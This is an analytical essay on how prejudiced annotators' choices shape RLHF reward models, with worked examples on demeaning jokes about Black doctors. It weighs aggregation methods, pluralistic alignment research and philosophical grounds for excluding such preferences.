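P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two responses' rewards. If they are equal, the probability is 50%. Training fits the rewards to the annotators' choices, and for a single pair the best-fitting gap, r(A) − r(B), is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's votes to B's.

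In a hypothetical comparison of the two jokes, 63 of 90 annotators choose B and 27 choose A. Of those 27, 20 choose A because they share the contempt it expresses for Black doctors, and seven choose it for other reasons, such as its timing. B has 70% of the votes, so the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Without the 20 prejudiced annotators, B would have 63 of 70 votes, or 90%, and the gap would be about 2.20. The prejudiced annotators therefore cut the penalty for the demeaning joke by more than half, even though they were outvoted.

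In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the effect of such a gap in an ideal training run. The trained model produces each response with probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(β × reward), where β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. The table is for a model that starts out equally likely to tell either joke and tells no others.

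| What the 20 prejudiced annotators do | Votes for B | Reward gap | Demeaning jokes at β = 1 | Demeaning jokes at β = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose A | 70% | 0.85 | 30% | 7.3% |
| Choose at random | 81% | 1.46 | 19% | 1.2% |
| Don't take part | 90% | 2.20 | 10% | 0.14% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the annotators' split. At β = 3 the demeaning joke is rare in every row, but about fifty times as common in the first row as in the last. Harder training also magnifies a narrow majority. If 55% of annotators had chosen the demeaning joke, the gap would be only 0.20 in its favour, but at β = 10 the model would produce it 88% of the time.

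The middle row is included because evidence about toxicity labels doesn't transfer directly to comparisons. Sap and colleagues' annotators with higher racist-beliefs scores found anti-Black posts less offensive, but they may not have liked the posts. Someone who finds both jokes harmless has no reason to prefer the demeaning one, and may choose the one with the better punchline. An annotator who is lenient about everything may therefore do less damage in a comparison than one who enjoys the contempt.

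A majority vote would change the result, because the data would record only that B won, and the 27 votes for A would no longer weaken the penalty. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers reduce the choices to a single winner before they fit the reward model. On this pair, a majority vote protects Black people better than keeping every choice does. But if a coded stereotype won 55% of the votes, a majority vote would record only its win and drop the 45% cast against it.

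### How prejudiced choices can favour an evasive answer

Most prompts have more than two possible answers. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, Bradley-Terry training ranks these answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of annotators who prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

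Suppose a user asks why so few American doctors are Black. The first answer frankly describes discrimination in medical training, the second says vaguely that the causes are complicated, and the third says that Black students are less able. A hundred annotators rank the three answers as follows.

| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 | Frank | Vague | Stereotyped |
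| 30 | Vague | Frank | Stereotyped |
| 15 | Vague | Stereotyped | Frank |

The frank answer gets 55 of 100 votes against the vague answer and 85 against the stereotyped one, for an average score of 70. The vague answer gets 45 votes against the frank answer and all 100 against the stereotyped one, for an average of 72.5. The vague answer therefore ranks first, although most annotators prefer the frank one.

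If the 15 annotators in the last row had put the stereotyped answer last, the frank answer would have scored 77.5 and won. Instead, they ranked the stereotyped answer above the frank one, which changed the winner even though the stereotyped answer was nobody's first choice and came last overall with a score of 7.5. A developer who checked only whether the trained model repeated stereotypes would miss this effect.

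The Borda count generally favours answers that few people strongly reject. This lowers the rank of a racist joke that a minority loves and everyone else hates, but also of a frank answer about racism that a minority hates. Real reward models learn from a few comparisons per prompt and generalise across prompts, so they only approximate the Borda count.

### Serving the worst-off group

The simplest objection to a single reward model is that it serves small groups badly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that it learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. In one test, GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures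 were 72% and 42%, which is worse than chance for the smaller group.

Their remedy first sorts annotators into groups by their choices, without knowing who they are. It assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best predicts that person's choices, refits each reward model to its annotators, and repeats. It then trains a single language model. At each training step, it finds the group whose reward model gives the current responses the lowest average score and adjusts the language model to raise that score.

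In a stripped-down case, there are only two responses and two groups. The targeted group values only B, the handwriting joke, and a prejudiced group values only A, the demeaning one. Each group's satisfaction runs from 0 to 1. If the model tells the demeaning joke with probability p, the prejudiced group gets p and the targeted group gets 1 − p. The worse-off group gets:

min(p, 1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0.5, so a model that maximizes it tells the demeaning joke half the time. The formula doesn't include the sizes of the groups, so the result is the same whether the prejudiced group makes up 1% of annotators or half of them. With a single reward model at β = 1, the model would tell the joke 1% of the time if the group made up 1% of annotators.

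The real algorithm usually produces a less extreme outcome. It penalises the language model for moving far from its starting behaviour, so a model that rarely told demeaning jokes at first would probably still tell them less than half the time. It can also find compromises. If both groups valued a joke about waiting rooms at 0.6, the model could tell that joke every time and leave both better off than at 0.5. The algorithm also averages satisfaction over all prompts, so a prejudiced group that was happy with the model's recipes and travel advice might not be the worst-off group.

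Comparing rewards between groups is also difficult because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same number to all of a group's rewards fits its choices equally well. Suppose the targeted group's rewards run from −1 for the demeaning joke to 0 for the other, while the prejudiced group's still run from 0 to 1. The targeted group's average reward is now −p, which is never higher than the prejudiced group's, so the best p is 0. The model used to tell the demeaning joke half the time and now never tells it, although nobody's choices have changed. The developer has to decide where each group's zero lies, because the preference data don't determine it.

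Chakraborty and colleagues tested groups that differed over cheerfulness, brevity or simulated tastes, but none that differed in prejudice. Their algorithm sorted the simulated annotators correctly after four rounds, though the two groups were apparently equal in size. In one comparison, the resulting model beat the starting model for the smaller group 56% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on a single reward with a ten-to-one imbalance. The test used only 50 prompts, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence. *MPO* (2025) says that training several reward models takes a lot of compute and that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable, and it proposes an alternative that needs less compute.

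The algorithm also might not find a prejudiced group in ordinary preference data, because annotators differ about many things besides race and few prompts concern race. If the developer allows for only two groups, the algorithm may well separate people who like short answers from people who like long ones, with prejudiced annotators in both groups.

### A set of reward functions, or one for each user

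Another approach avoids averaging by keeping several reward functions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of reward functions pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of functions that score one response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. For the two jokes, reward functions with 30% of the total weight would favour the demeaning one. Each reward function is then used to train a separate language model.

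A developer can show users all of these language models' answers, merge the answers into one, let each user pick a model, or draw a model at random for each request. The table compares the last two options with the earlier methods for the two jokes. It covers the case where 70% of annotators and 70% of users prefer the handwriting joke, and each model in the calibrated set always tells the joke that its reward function scores higher.

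| Method | Demeaning jokes | Who receives them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single reward model, β = 3 | 7% | Anyone who asks for a joke |
| Worst-off group, stripped-down case | 50% | Anyone who asks for a joke |
| Calibrated set, model drawn at random | 30% | Anyone who asks for a joke |
| Each user picks a model | 30% | Users who prefer them |

With random draws, a Black user who asked for a joke would get the demeaning one 30% of the time. With personalisation, that user would not see it, but people who enjoy the joke would reliably get it and might pass it on. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues keep their sets small partly because they worry that extreme personalisation reinforces existing biases and creates echo chambers.

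They also recognise that a calibrated set could contain reward functions with extreme or undesirable views, and prove that a developer can drop strong outliers while keeping the set approximately calibrated. But they define an outlier by how often a reward function disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator across all prompts. Suppose that a mainstream function and a prejudiced one both disagree with annotators 20% of the time, except on the 2% of pairs that concern Black people. On those pairs, the mainstream function disagrees with 30% of annotators and the prejudiced one with 70%. Overall, they disagree 20.2% and 21.0% of the time. The proof only covers dropping functions that disagree more than twice as often as the best possible one, so the prejudiced function would stay.

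The reward functions also don't correspond to groups of people. Developers fit them to vote shares without using annotators' identities, and many combinations of views can produce the same shares. A function that scores demeaning jokes highly might also reward things that no prejudiced annotator likes. A developer could still test each function on matched pairs, as with a classifier's separate heads, and remove any that applies a selective standard.

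The researchers suggest that a shared standard may be appropriate for safety, and that the case for several reward functions is strongest where views of right behaviour inherently differ. But prejudiced annotators and their critics would disagree about whether demeaning jokes are a matter of safety or of differing views.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) draws a similar line with the word "reasonable". It distinguishes models that match a population's distribution of answers, models that users can steer towards a perspective, and models that present a range of "reasonable" responses. Only the last definition itself gives a reason to leave out the demeaning joke, and it requires someone to decide what is reasonable.

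In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) require that people support or validate the range of views. None of the 70 works they reviewed met their criteria for testing such a range against the judgments of particular subgroups. They also warn that a model can match a whole population's answers while getting every group wrong. If two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, a model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall 50%.

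### What experiments with real annotators show

All these calculations assume that differences between annotators carry over into the trained models. Ali and colleagues tested this by training separate models on different groups' ratings. Their prompts all concerned gender, and men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings produced responses that scored 0.035 lower on the paper's toxicity scale than responses from models trained on men's. This result combines seven language models and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002).

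This is the most direct evidence here that a group's leniency can carry over to a language model, but it isn't evidence about prejudice. Ali and colleagues didn't measure sexist attitudes, so the men's lower ratings may have come from principle or from not recognising an insult. Both men and women also disagreed a good deal among themselves (α = 0.38 in each group). The researchers trained the models directly on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model, though their method is based on the same Bradley-Terry formula.

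For race and politics, the study compared models trained on ratings of emotional awareness, because toxicity ratings didn't differ significantly between those groups. Models trained on white annotators' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on Black annotators' ratings, but another language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned those scores. Black annotators had rated the same responses as more emotionally aware than white annotators had, so they may have used a different standard. GPT-4o-mini's scores matched those of human experts 85% of the time, which doesn't show that Black annotators would have given the same scores.

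How the researchers combined the ratings made a larger difference than whether men or women had supplied them.

| Toxicity ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
| --- | --- |
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| First annotator's rating only | 0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. But averaging the ratings did about as well as keeping every rating, even though averaging hides disagreement, as majority voting does. Both methods use all the annotators' ratings of every response. When about three annotators use a five-point scale, there may not be a majority rating. For example, ratings of 2, 3 and 5 have an average but no majority. So the experiment supports using all the ratings more clearly than it supports preserving disagreement,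 and it doesn't show what prejudiced ratings contributed.

*Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing for a selective standard. The researchers showed 1,000 annotators pairs of similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different groups, and asked whether it would be fair to delete only one. This resembles the target swap, except that annotators saw both versions at once. The researchers chose 1,500 pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

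White and non-white annotators did not differ significantly in how often they wanted equal treatment, and neither did Republicans and Democrats. Political independents wanted it more often than Democrats, and people with only a high-school education wanted it more often than graduates. Age also mattered, but the paper's text and table give opposite directions for the effect. However, the analysis grouped together everyone who would accept unequal treatment, so it does not distinguish annotators who would delete only attacks on Black people from those who would delete only attacks on white people.

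Lerner and colleagues then trained classifiers on different groups' answers. The classifier trained on white annotators predicted non-white annotators' answers slightly better than the one trained on non-white annotators did (58.4% against 55.6%, where guessing gives 50%). Giving each group's classifier an equal vote raised accuracy for non-white annotators from 56.5% to 60.5% and for white annotators from 63.0% to 68.4%. Equal weighting may have helped, but several classifiers voting together often beat a single one anyway.

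The researchers trained these classifiers on what annotators thought the average American would say, because they had too few of the annotators' own opinions to train on. Lerner and colleagues think it's reasonable to assume that a reward model would also pass on its annotators' preferences, but they didn't train one.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models on matching texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for the African American Language texts, and often scored those texts lower. A language model trained on such scores would learn to avoid the dialect.

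The pattern resembles the higher offensiveness ratings that conservative annotators gave to African American English in Sap and colleagues' second study, but the cause may be different. Reward models that only copied annotators' dislike of the dialect would probably not predict those annotators' judgments less accurately. Too little training on the dialect could explain part of the result.

Most disagreement in preference data probably has nothing to do with prejudice. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories and found that most cases came from vague requests or from the style of the responses. So if an annotator prefers a response with a demeaning joke, that is only weak evidence of prejudice, because the annotator may have liked the response's length or delivery. Preference comparisons are harder to interpret than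 toxicity ratings because they can reflect any difference between two responses, not just toxicity.

None of these studies measured annotators' racial attitudes and then trained a reward model on their choices. The link between racist beliefs and lenient toxicity ratings is fairly well supported, and Ali and colleagues' result suggests that leniency can survive training. How often prejudiced annotators choose the more demeaning response is unknown, and in the example of the two jokes, the reward gap is 0.85 or 1.46 depending on the rate assumed.

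### Feedback from language models

A developer could avoid prejudiced annotators by having a language model choose between the responses. In Constitutional AI, for example, the developer writes a list of principles, and a language model judges which response follows them better. Like prescriptive annotation, this replaces a survey of opinion with rules that outsiders can read. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out that this only shifts the disagreement to the principles, because people still have to agree on them and decide what to do when they conflict.

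A single judge also provides only one view. If it chooses the handwriting joke every time, no votes for the demeaning joke weaken the penalty on it. But if it misses a coded stereotype, such as the one in the white history month post, no Black annotator can dissent, and the reward model learns the mistake from labels that all agree.

Using several language models as judges may not help much. The three models that Brown and colleagues tested leaned only slightly towards particular groups of annotators, but within each dataset they tended to lean the same way. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups isn't a substantial concern. But they knew only annotators' demographics and compared labels for single texts, so the study can't show whether the models reflect prejudiced annotators' views or how they would choose between two responses.

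The evidence of uniformity is stronger for what language models write. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses that expressed different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. They also had 21 language models answer the same everyday prompts. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. The study doesn't concern prejudice, and traditional values shouldn't be mistaken for it. The study also doesn't show which responses the models would choose as judges. But if their judgments resemble their writing, replacing annotators with language models would remove many ordinary opinions along with the prejudiced ones.

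This uniformity also affects human feedback, because annotators usually choose between responses that a language model wrote. On average, only 15% of the models' sets of four responses included one with traditional values. When the researchers asked a model for four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%, and standard training methods learned people's differing preferences better.

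For the joke about doctors, more varied responses could have mixed effects. If the starting model never produces a demeaning joke, prejudiced annotators can't choose one, but the reward model's training data also contain no direct evidence that such jokes deserve a low score. If a developer adds demeaning jokes so that annotators can reject them, prejudiced annotators can also choose them.

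## On what grounds may a pipeline refuse to count a preference?

When annotators compared the two jokes, 20 chose the demeaning one because they shared its contempt for Black doctors. Suppose they told the developer why. Leaving out their choices would more than double the penalty on that joke, but the developer would need a reason to treat these 20 differently from the other 70. Disapproving of their preference isn't enough, since nearly every annotator disapproves of somebody else's preferences.

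Utilitarian philosophers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Preference utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies people's preferences. If they count every preference, a large enough crowd that enjoys seeing someone humiliated can outweigh the victim. Several philosophers have therefore proposed grounds for leaving some preferences out. (A toxicity rating is a judgment and not a wish, but a pipeline uses it much like one.)

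### Mistakes and ill will

The economist John Harsanyi, a preference utilitarian, gives two grounds for excluding a preference in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*. One is that the preference rests on a mistake. He separates manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a calm state of mind. He counts only true preferences. If an annotator gives the white history month post a rating of 1 because she has never heard of "white pride" as a slogan, the developer should use the rating she would give after learning about it.

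Some cruel preferences would survive any amount of information, so Harsanyi also excludes "clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". In his view, we have a duty to help satisfy other people's preferences because we owe them goodwill. Goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt someone else out of spite, so the developer has no duty to count the 20 choices.

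Harsanyi excludes only the hostile part of a spiteful person's personality and still counts the rest. That is a reason to drop the 20 choices but keep the 20 annotators, who can judge which of two recipes is clearer as well as anyone. Vallentyne (1991), in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, remarks that almost everyone has some suspect attitudes, and his examples include envious and meddlesome ones as well as racist ones. A developer who dropped every annotator with a suspect attitude would have almost nobody left.

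To apply the second ground, the developer has to know an annotator's motive, which is seldom clear from the ratings. Harsanyi doesn't offer a test and leaves the problem for another occasion. He complains that the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who argued that people must respect one another's interests only if those interests are legitimate, gave no clear criterion for legitimacy.

Not all prejudice is malicious, either. Harsanyi's later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* describes how people transfer an attitude from one person to another. Someone who had a bad teacher may resent a stranger years later because of a similar face or accent, which Harsanyi says makes no sense. A patient who distrusts all Black doctors after one bad appointment is doing the same thing. If he would give up the attitude after thinking it through, it was a mistake and doesn't count. But he might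 still keep it, while believing nothing false about Black doctors and wishing them no harm. Neither ground clearly excludes that preference, and whoever wrote "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference" claims to have it.

### Preferences about how other people fare

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin looked at what a preference is about instead of its motive. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, a short summary of the debate, his *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) distinguishes personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He argued that treating people as equals means counting only personal preferences, because counting external ones counts some people twice.

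Suppose a hospital has one job and two equally good candidates, one Black and one white. Ten patients have no stake in the appointment but want Black people to have fewer good jobs. If the hospital counts only the candidates' own wishes, they tie. If it also counts the patients' wishes, the white candidate wins eleven to one. The Black candidate then loses because other people think less of him, and in effect the white candidate's wish is counted eleven times.

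The same is true of contempt when annotators choose the demeaning joke because they want Black doctors mocked. But an annotator who says "I just found it funnier" is reporting a personal preference, even if contempt is why he found it funnier. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) treats personal preferences based on external ones as a separate problem. If the developer counts the annotator's amusement, the data will record prejudice as taste, but excluding it means guessing at motives again.

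Dworkin's distinction also excludes far more than prejudice. On the invented panel, the annotator who rated the post 4 isn't Black, and may have chosen that rating out of a belief that Black doctors deserve respect. If so, the rating expresses a preference about how others fare, and the distinction would exclude it. Applied strictly, the distinction could leave only the two 5s, the same two ratings that Fleisig and colleagues' method would use.

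### Filtering before or after the count

In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (2010) compares output filters with input filters. An output filter rules out certain results however many people want them. Constitutional rights mostly work like this, including the rights that Dworkin thought should block decisions driven by external preferences. An input filter leaves certain preferences out of the count. In a preference pipeline, software that blocks demeaning jokes before users see them is an output filter, and removing the 20 choices from the preference data is an input filter.

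Goodin favours input filters, partly because people's objectionable preferences can still affect the choice among whatever options remain. For example, on the question about why so few American doctors are Black, the vague answer won because of the 15 annotators who preferred the stereotyped answer to the frank one.

| What the developer does | Which answer ranks first |
| --- | --- |
| Blocks the stereotyped answer after training | Vague, by a score of 72.5 to 70 |
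| Removes it before annotators compare the answers | Frank, by 55 votes to 45 |
| Removes it and also leaves out the 15 annotators' choices | Frank, by 55 votes to 30 |

Blocking the stereotyped answer at the end does not affect the vague one. Removing the stereotyped answer earlier changes the winner here, although the 15 annotators still narrow the margin.

He also argues that counting a degrading preference is disrespectful even if it doesn't change the outcome. A Black annotator might reasonably object if she learned that the developer had weighed other people's contempt for her against her wish not to be demeaned, even if the developer had decided in her favor.

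Goodin wants to justify input filters without appealing to any ideal that the people concerned don't hold, so he looks for grounds within their own preferences. He calls this laundering, and gives five grounds for it. People may have chosen with poor information, as Harsanyi also says. They may wish they didn't have a preference, like an annotator who laughs at the demeaning joke and is ashamed of it. They may have agreed to give up their meddlesome preferences if everyone else does. Their preference may conflict with another that it logically depends on. Or it may conflict with the reason for counting preferences at all, which Goodin, following Harsanyi, takes to be human sympathy.

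Annotators who are ashamed of their prejudice are the easiest case, but many prejudiced people aren't ashamed. A bargain could persuade some of them. For example, a Christian might give up jokes about Black doctors in return for protection from jokes about Christians. Someone in a secure majority has less reason to accept. If they refuse, the developer is relying on a bargain that the annotator ought to have made but didn't.

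Goodin's argument from logical dependence is ingenious but not very convincing. He says that a sadist enjoys humiliating people only because society recognises their dignity, and so implicitly wants public policy to respect that dignity. But someone can enjoy a joke about people he sincerely considers inferior, and his enjoyment doesn't depend on anyone respecting them. Goodin himself accepts that laundering preferences more thoroughly may require ideals from outside people's preferences.

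He also observes that people launder their own preferences when they decide things together. Anthropologists found that Thai villagers voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and that the community's interests became more important to them during the discussion. A developer could try asking annotators which joke an assistant should tell everyone, instead of which one they prefer. An annotator who laughed at the demeaning joke might still choose the other one. This takes little effort and doesn't require knowing anyone's motives. However, annotators usually work alone and don't have to answer to a group. Dworkin could also object that the new question asks for a preference about what other people get, which is exactly what he wanted to leave out.

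### Reasonable disagreement

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls started from disagreement instead of preferences. He thought free people will always disagree about religion and morality, even when they reason carefully, because the evidence is complex and their lives differ. He called this reasonable pluralism. People are reasonable in his sense if they offer others terms of cooperation that free and equal citizens could accept, and keep to those terms when others do.

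Someone who defends the freedom to tell racist jokes can offer terms that others could accept as equals, since the freedom would also cover jokes about him. But a Black citizen could not, as an equal, accept the term "You will be demeaned for my amusement." Rawls was concerned with a society's basic political institutions, so applying his idea to a chatbot's jokes stretches it.

None of the four wrote about toxicity labels. The table shows what their reasoning seems to imply.

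| Preference | Harsanyi | Dworkin | Goodin | Rawls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A contemptuous person's wish to see Black doctors mocked | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |
| A sincere view that anyone may tell such jokes | Count | Leave out, but protect free speech as a right | Count | Count |
| A Black person's wish not to be demeaned | Count | Count | Count | Count |
| A Black person's wish to silence the joke's author | Depends on the motive | Leave out | Leave out if people have agreed to tolerate each other | Count if she would accept the same rule for herself |

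The tests give the same result for contempt and for the wish not to be demeaned, but not for the wish to silence someone. Harsanyi's list of antisocial feelings includes resentment, and people have good reason to resent insults. A developer who searched the data for hostility might therefore remove a Black annotator's anger at racists along with the racists' contempt for her. Asking what each person wants works better here, because a developer can count her wish not to be demeaned, which concerns her own treatment, without counting her wish that the comment's author lose his account.

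### Objections to leaving anything out

Whoever decides which preferences are prejudiced has political views too, and is unlikely to be an annotator. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) notes that the people with authority over annotators, such as project managers and clients, often choose which values a dataset prioritises.

Counting every preference isn't neutral either. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that annotators may not represent the population and that each sees only a small share of the possible responses. Halpern and colleagues add that fitting one reward to conflicting choices hides how the conflict between them was settled. Kazeev and Phan (2026), who oppose training AI on aggregated preferences, say in *Position* that the result reflects whichever people the annotation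 budget happened to cover. So a developer can't avoid taking sides by counting everything. It doesn't follow that a developer should be trusted with a further power to exclude preferences, and that power could still be subject to the usual safeguards, such as dividing it and allowing appeals.

Exclusion may also suppress views that are unpopular but defensible. A filter that removed every rating of 1 for the white history month post would drop the one based on a narrow definition of racism and the one based on ignorance, along with the hostile one. Excluding a rating only when there is good evidence of hostility would reduce this problem, but such evidence is rare, so most prejudiced ratings would stay in the data. The objection is therefore strong against a broad filter on ratings, but weaker against a rule about what the model may say. Such a rule overrules the annotator with the narrow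 definition on the joke, but nobody calls him a racist or discards his other ratings.

Secrecy makes either kind of filter worse, because annotators can't contest the removal of their ratings and users can't know about it. Kazeev and Phan propose publishing each version of the limits with reasons, and letting affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge them. They think explicit limits can be easier to contest than the norms hidden in preference data. They also point out that a legitimate procedure can produce bad norms, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. That doesn't justify secrecy, because even a good norm can be applied badly, and outsiders can't point out errors in a filter they don't know about. Publishing does have a drawback if the filter concerns motives, because prejudiced annotators can learn which answers to avoid. A published rule about content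 doesn't have this problem, because whether a joke is demeaning doesn't depend on what annotators say about themselves.

The critics' best example is homosexuality, which American psychiatrists officially classed as a mental disorder until 1973. A developer who removed "deviant" preferences in 1960 would have removed those of gay people. Kazeev and Phan cite a United Nations report that 67 countries still criminalise consensual same-sex activity.

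The ground for exclusion matters, though. A gay man's wish to live with his partner is a personal preference without malice, while his neighbours' wish to stop him is an external one. Dworkin's test would have protected him from the majority, whereas a filter for unusual opinions would have discarded his preference. Even a good test can fail when the people applying it share the prejudice of their time, and his neighbours might have said they were only protecting their own families. This is a reason to keep excluded ratings on file, so that someone can restore them later.

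### What alignment researchers propose

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than to find the true morality. Kazeev and Phan count him among those who derive limits from human rights or deliberation. Like Rawls, he would ask whether the people a principle affects could accept it, so the fact that the 20 annotators feel contempt wouldn't be enough to make it count.

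Vincent Conitzer and co-authors (2024) argue that social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences, should guide alignment when people's feedback conflicts. Developers would choose a voting rule for the properties they want it to have. Dai and Fleisig say this work concentrates on properties related to how voters behave, and they suggest additional approaches.

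Unanimity is one of the properties that Dai and Fleisig adapt to reward models. If every voter prefers one response to another by more than some margin, the reward model must score the preferred response higher by more than that margin. This would protect Black people from the demeaning joke only if everyone preferred the other response, so a single prejudiced voter would remove the guarantee. Dai and Fleisig see room for more explicit thought about which kinds of disagreement matter.

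They also point out that a choice doesn't show how much someone cares. A person may prefer both longer answers and answers without gender stereotypes, but care much more about avoiding the stereotypes. When annotators compare the two jokes, a Black annotator's vote against being demeaned counts the same as somebody else's vote for a better punchline. Giving more weight to strong preferences would correct this without excluding anyone. But it would also give more weight to an intense racist than to a mild one, so a developer might still want grounds for excluding some preferences.

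Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors (2025) reject the idea that alignment means matching preferences. As Kazeev and Phan summarise it, the proposal is to align AI with standards that all relevant stakeholders have negotiated. Kazeev and Phan object that the procedure may endorse harmful values if some of the parties hold them. The risk depends on the kind of negotiation. If the parties decide by majority, Black people can be outvoted. If everyone has to accept the standard, Black people can refuse one that permits contempt for them, but prejudiced parties can refuse its replacement. The negotiators then need a test of which refusals are reasonable, and Rawls and Gabriel face the same problem.

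### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan want minimum standards that no preference can override, with room for disagreement beyond them. Competence is the model's objective, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how the model may pursue it. If it meets the minimum standards, the model can adapt its language and manners to local custom, and can reflect different views on matters such as individualism or economic growth.

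Their best argument is that harmful preferences are often common. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. They also say that countries where most people oppose homosexuality have well over two billion adults in total, though that figure seems to include every adult in those countries, not only those who hold the view. A developer who followed local majorities would have to build models that endorse such views. A fixed limit on outputs is useful in a preference pipeline because it still applies when many annotators are prejudiced.

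Whether this floor would stop the model demeaning Black doctors depends on the form that the contempt takes.

| What a user asks for | Part of the floor that excludes it |
| --- | --- |
| An explanation that there are few Black doctors because Black students are less able | Accuracy |
| A fake patient complaint against a Black doctor | Honesty and lawfulness |
| A joke that demeans Black doctors | None clearly |
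| A post saying "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference" | None clearly |

The joke is lawful in the United States, and someone who tells a joke isn't usually asserting a fact. The post expresses a taste, and a model can draft it for a user without presenting the taste as its own. Competence might even count in the joke's favour, because Kazeev and Phan define success by the user's goal, and a funnier insult better serves a user who wants to laugh at Black doctors.

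Kazeev and Phan do say that safety boundaries against lawful but harmful outputs remain, and these could exclude the joke. But they don't derive the boundaries from the four parts of the floor or explain how to draw them. They also treat reproducing a population's misogyny as a violation of the floor, yet elsewhere they say that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark and so "must be aggregated". Much contempt meets their own criterion for a value that belongs above the floor, which is that no benchmark makes one side correct and neither side requires falsehood, incompetence or lawbreaking.

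Following the law can work against targeted groups. Kazeev and Phan think that when a law requires a model to omit something, developers should comply as narrowly as they can and disclose the omission where the law permits. A country that bans favourable descriptions of gay couples could get a model that omits such descriptions. They would let a model decline to discuss the topic, but not assert something it represents as false.

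A developer could add a fifth requirement, that the model not demean people for the group they belong to. This would cover the joke. Kazeev and Phan defend their floor by saying that each requirement in it is based on something outside people's preferences, as accuracy is based on reality. The new requirement would need a similar basis. One candidate is Cercas Curry and colleagues' account of hate as the use of shared stereotypes, but it doesn't settle whose norms to apply in borderline cases.

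### Five policies

A developer who accepts some ground for exclusion still has to decide how to act on it. Dropping prejudiced annotators and setting a rule for the model's outputs would both protect Black people from the joke, but they would treat the annotators very differently.

| Policy | What it protects | What it risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count everything | Unpopular opinions, and annotators from false accusations | Prejudiced choices weaken penalties or win outright |
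| Drop prejudiced annotators | Targeted groups, on every prompt | Losing good judgments on other subjects, and excluding the wrong people |
| Drop or down-weight particular ratings | Targeted groups, and the annotators' other opinions | Mistaking principle or ignorance for hostility |
| Fix a rule and allow disagreement within it | Targeted groups, without judging anyone's motives | Errors and gaps in the rule affect every user |
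| Keep every rating but limit what it may decide | The record of disagreement, and the chance to correct mistakes | Disputes over the limits, and leaks of sensitive data |

Counting each of the 20 prejudiced choices as half a vote would put the penalty on the demeaning joke at 1.31, compared with 0.85 if they count fully and 2.20 if they are excluded. This hedges against mistakes about motives, but it is odd in principle. If choices made out of contempt should not influence the model, they should get no weight at all, and a sincere choice should get a full vote.

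Mistakes about which annotators to drop have a large effect because few chose the demeaning joke. If the developer also dropped the seven who chose it for its timing, nobody left in the data would prefer it, and the best-fitting penalty would have no upper limit. Developers can keep the penalty finite, but the reward model would still be trained as if all the annotators had agreed, when seven had sincerely disagreed.

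Dropping annotators removes more than their choices on this pair. If each of the 20 compared 500 pairs and only ten pairs concerned race, the developer would lose 9,800 choices about other subjects to remove 200 that might reflect prejudice. Harsanyi's reason for excluding only the hostile part of a personality counts against this policy. Dropping an annotator makes more sense when that person has sabotaged the data or used the job to harass colleagues, because the developer then has a reason to distrust all of their work.

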